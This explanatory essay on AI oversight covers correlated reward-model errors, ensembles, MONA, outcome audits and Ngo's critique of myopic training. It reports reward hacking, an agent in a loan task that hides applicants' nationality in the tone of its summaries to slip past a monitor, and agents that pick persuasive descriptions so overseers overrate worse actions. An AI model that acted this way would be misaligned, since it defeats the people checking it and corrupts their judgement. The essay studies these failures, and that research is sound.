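To see how much disagreement among reward models can miss, split the error of each model j into a part c that all models share and a part u(j) of its own, with all parts independent. For the average of J models,

variance of the error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

while the expected disagreement is Var(u)(J − 1)/J. The shared part doesn't appear in the disagreement, and adding models doesn't reduce it.

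If five models all score a response close to 10, its true approval could be 10, or it could be 3 with every model scoring it about 7 too high. The scores are the same in both cases, so we can't tell which is true from the scores alone. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and conclude that the overseer needs outside evidence or further assumptions about the errors.

A common summary is the number of independent models that would give an equally accurate average,

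J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the models' errors. With ρ = 0.5, ten models are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than two.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language models acting as judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. About half of these unanimous mistakes were the wrong answer "contradiction", so the judges' errors leaned in the same direction. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and choosing judges with different model families, prompts or training seeds did not remove the shared errors.

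These counts come from judges scoring fixed sets of answers. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) studied reward models under optimisation and found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Ensembles worked better when their members differed from the start of pretraining than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Some hacks still earned high rewards from every member because they all made similar errors.

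Newer tests had similar results. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a language model on the combined judgement of several evaluators. The model's accuracy on school maths problems rose at first and then fell, while the reward kept rising. Training with a single evaluator ended the same way.

Afrin and Shihab compared ways of combining the scores of five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each maths problem. Averaging the scores led to better choices than using a single model, and overrated the chosen answers less. Two more cautious rules, taking the minimum score and subtracting a penalty for disagreement, were hardly better than averaging. Each led to a correct answer on 13 of 120 problems, compared with 12 for the average. The test had little power to detect a difference, because the small model that wrote the answers produced a correct one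 for only 41% of the problems.

### A study in which caution backfired

Developers often train a language model cautiously on recorded comparisons and then let it improve against a reward model. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, June 2026) reported that the cautious first stage increased later reward hacking.

They trained Qwen3-14B with direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Its parameter β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its reference policy. They used three values of β, then trained each resulting model against the average score of three smaller reward models while tracking its true accuracy on school maths problems.

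They measured hacking as the reward divided by its starting value, minus accuracy divided by its starting value. The damage is the sum of the positive values of this gap over the run.

| β | Damage | Disagreement among reward models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The damage rises with β, but this is weak evidence, since three results would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. The second stage's penalty for change also grew with β, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the first stage.

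The damage measure is also fragile. It counts only the stretches where the gap was positive, but for most of each run the gap was negative, meaning that accuracy had grown more than the reward, each relative to its starting value. At the lowest β the gap reached about −3 million, presumably because a starting value was close to zero.

Sahoo and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a cautious model produces a narrower range of responses and so has fewer legitimate ways to improve. But the three models had nearly identical entropy, a measure of this variety, after the first stage (0.81 to 0.82), and the most cautious model's variety increased slightly in the second. In their proof, entropy also rises with β, while their proposition states the reverse.

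The effect is still possible in principle. The bound on the overestimate depends on both the distance from a reference policy and the overseer's errors under that policy. Cautious training in the first stage changes the reference policy for the second, and the overseer's errors may not be smaller under the new policy. Developers would have to measure those errors again before relying on the same margin.

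### Subtracting a measured bias

Offset-free control estimates a constant disturbance, such as a leak, and cancels its effect. An overseer could try something similar by auditing a sample of approved actions once their outcomes are known and comparing those outcomes with the original estimates.

Suppose audits show that the overseer overrates actions by 3 on average, and that its error never differs from this average by more than 1. The overestimate then lies between 2 and 4. Without a correction, the overseer needs a margin of 4. Subtracting 3 from every estimate reduces the required margin to 1.

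This gains less than it seems to. If actions must have a true approval of at least 5, the uncorrected rule requires a score of 9. The corrected rule subtracts 3 from the score and requires the result to be at least 6, so the original score must still be at least 9. The tank's controller gained room because the pump removed the leak's effect on the level, whereas subtracting 3 from a score has no effect on the action.

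The correction helps when the bias differs between kinds of action. Suppose the overseer overrates ambitious plans by 3 and routine ones by 0, give or take 1 in both cases. An overseer who knows only that no overestimate exceeds 4 has to require a score of 9 from every action. With separate corrections, ambitious plans still need a 9, but routine ones need only a 6. The corrections also remove the ambitious plans' advantage in the ranking.

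**The audit has to include the actions the agent currently takes.** *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example where a model is accurate on average, is trained on randomised data and passes validation on separate data, yet the option it recommends is worthless. The optimiser picks that option from a region with little data, where the model is wrong. Similarly, if an overseer overrates one action in a thousand by 20 and judges the rest correctly, an audit of randomly chosen actions finds an average bias of 0.02, but an agent that has learned to find the overrated actions scores 20 too high every time.

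Even an audit of the agent's current actions soon becomes outdated, because training on the corrected scores moves the agent towards actions the overseer still overrates. Auditing after each small round of training would reduce this problem, but an action's true result may take months to appear.

**Audits need a lot of data.** If 100 audited actions all have errors within 1, up to 3% of such actions could still have larger errors at 95% confidence, and training may favour those actions. Hu and Tang found that 64 problems never used for selection were enough to remove the average bias from a reported improvement, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 percentage points.

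Measuring the spread of the errors is harder. If the audit's measure of the outcome is noisy, the noise looks like an error that all the reward models share. Afrin and Shihab remove the noise by using two outcome measures whose errors are independent. With 80 pairs of answers, however, their guaranteed limit was uninformative because the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the estimated variance was typically 0.017. They calculate that a useful limit would require around 100,000 pairs.

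### When outcomes enter the approval

The obvious way to use outcomes is to include them directly in each action's approval. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task, where the summary must not reveal the applicant's nationality. A frozen copy of the model read the agent's summary and made the decision. The score for that decision became the approval for the summary.

Hacking returned even though training was still short-sighted. The agent conveyed the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen copy responded to the tone. Such a signal can be subtle. In a transcript from ordinary training, the applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary presented these figures as a favourable ratio when the application said she was Welsh, but as leaving her very little to spend when it said she was English.

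The agent could still learn how the frozen copy reacts, even though the copy could not learn to cooperate with it. The causal diagram again had an arrow from later events to the approval.

Farquhar and colleagues order six ways of constructing approval, from the safest to the least safe:

| Source of the approval | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Useful actions score badly if the overseer couldn't carry out the rest |
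| The overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | The overseer can misjudge the action |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | The predictor may foresee a hack and price it in without telling the overseer |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in reality | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator pays |
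| The agent finishes the task in reality | The method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second to be the right choice in many cases and used it in their main experiments. The third shows that the danger can return even if nobody observes an outcome. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality, expect a correct decision and bid the price up. The overseer would then reward the hack without knowing about it.

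Nobody has mapped this range in a realistic setting. Heath built software to start mapping it in the gridworld, but the training runs were too short to show where hacking returns.

### Keeping audits apart from the reward

A possible compromise is to let outcomes affect training only through broad averages. The overseer scores each action before its outcome occurs, as in MONA. Separately, auditors study a sample of past actions and publish one correction for each category of action. These corrections apply only to later training.

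This weakens the link between an action and its own reward. With 1,000 audits in a category, an action that makes its outcome look 10 points better changes the average by 0.01 points. The change arrives later and benefits other actions, and the agent's current step gets no credit for that benefit.

But outcomes still influence training through the categories. A single correction for all actions leaves their ranking unchanged. Separate corrections for each category can change the ranking, which can improve it but can also reinforce a hack. If auditors put confident and cautious loan summaries in different categories, and confident ones lead to higher-scoring decisions because they carry a hidden signal, the correction will raise approval for confident summaries. If every possible action had its own category, the method would amount to ordinary training on delayed outcomes.

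The auditors would also have to check how the agent reached its result. In the loan task, decisions that used nationality scored higher than honest ones, so auditors who looked only at the scores would conclude that the overseer had underrated the hack. Auditors can check a small sample more thoroughly than an overseer can check every step.

No published experiment seems to have tested this design. Heath's short runs came fairly close, since the classifiers learned from past episodes. The gridworld would suit a first test because researchers could refine the categories step by step and see when the agent starts to block the camera.

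### Are small approval errors less dangerous?

MONA relies on the assumption that a flawed overseer does less harm by judging single steps than by setting a reward for the agent to pursue over a long time. Farquhar and colleagues cite an objection from Richard Ngo, who argued in 2020 that myopic training (training on feedback for the next step alone) has clear drawbacks and no clear safety benefit.

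One of Ngo's arguments is mathematical. Take any approval function q(s, a) and define a reward

R = q(s, a) − γ · max over a′ of q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state. Rearranging gives q = R + γ max q, the equation that defines the best achievable total reward. An agent that maximises R over the long run therefore chooses the same actions as one that maximises q at each step. Whatever dangerous behaviour one kind of training can favour, some version of the other can favour as well.

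Defenders of myopic training accept the equation but say it doesn't account for which mistakes people make. Someone who writes a simple reward, such as points in a boat race, may not notice that the boat can earn more by circling than by finishing, but would not approve of the circling if they watched it. Long-run rewards also tend to favour gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, because both help with almost any goal. When an agent is trained on approval instead, each such step has to look good to the overseer.

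If approval is within ε of the true long-run value, an agent that follows it can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ) in total. An agent that pursues a reward over the long run can lose just as much if that reward is wrong by up to ε at every step. Since the worst-case loss is the same, the dispute is about which errors are likely and how they combine.

Suppose a harmful plan takes ten steps and the overseer wrongly approves each with probability 0.1. The whole plan passes once in ten billion tries if the mistakes are independent, but it can pass once in ten if they all come from one misconception. The defenders' argument requires the overseer's judgements to be at least partly independent. Ngo replies that they aren't, because the overseer evaluates every step by asking whether it leads to the same goal. The evidence on shared errors among reward models supports Ngo, at least for overseers that are language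 models.

Ngo's other main objection is that approval requires the overseer to know in advance which actions lead to a good outcome, whereas ordinary training only requires someone to recognise the outcome. For Go, the overseer would have had to understand AlphaGo's moves before AlphaGo could learn them. Ngo adds that an overseer who can predict an agent's plan in enough detail to reward it can also be manipulated by it. For example, to judge the first paragraph of a novel, the overseer might have to imagine the rest, including passages that would change the overseer's mind about AI.

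The defenders reply that the overseer should be stronger than the agent, for instance a person with several AI assistants and much more time per decision. The agent could still find strategies that are new to people, as long as this overseer could have found them too. This answers the objection only while developers can keep the overseer stronger than the agent.

The two sides also discussed having the overseer wait until the end of an episode and approve each action knowing the outcome. Ngo warned that this would give the agent a reason to manipulate the overseer over many steps, and the loan experiment later produced this kind of failure.

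The main MONA experiments also support the defenders, because ordinary training led to hacking and MONA did not, even though both used the same flawed scores. But the flaws in those scores did not specifically favour the hack. In one run of the loan task, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The agent with ordinary training still left nationality out of its text and hid it in the tone. The researchers suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. If so, the quality of the approval mattered little in that task, and the task is therefore a poor test of how much approval errors matter.

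### Persuading the overseer within one step

An agent that plans only one step ahead still gains by making an action look better than it is. If it has enough explanations to choose from, it may find one that makes the overseer overrate the action by more than the safety margin.

Suppose routine action B has a true approval of 7, and the overseer's errors about it have a standard deviation of 0.2. Action A has a true approval of 5, but the overseer understands it less well, so the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The agent can describe each action in many ways, and each description produces an independent error. The table shows the average score of the most persuasive description.

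| Descriptions tried | A | B | A minus 2 standard deviations | B minus 2 standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 7.6 |

With 1,000 descriptions, the worse action wins on the raw score, but pessimism corrects this. With a million, the worse action wins despite the margin. Training doesn't try a million descriptions of one action, but it can teach an agent which kinds of description score well. The horizon is one step in both cases, so it can't be shortened further.

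The overseer could refuse to read the agent's explanations. Farquhar and colleagues allow explanations, and acknowledge that explanations can make single-step hacking more likely. But without explanations, the overseer may not understand why an unusual action is good, and would reject more good actions.

Smaller steps leave less room to persuade the overseer, but they make it harder to see where a step leads, since the same click can be harmless in one plan and harmful in another.

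Showing the overseer outcomes would expose a misleading explanation. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Liang and others to reduce flattery by showing overseers the simulated results of an AI system's advice before they rate it. That may work against a single flattering answer, but it also makes approval depend on outcomes, which brought back multi-step hacking in the loan task. Farquhar and colleagues therefore prefer to keep basing approval on predictions and to address single-step hacks with scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people check work they could not judge alone. If those systems share the overseer's errors, an explanation that misleads the overseer may also mislead them.
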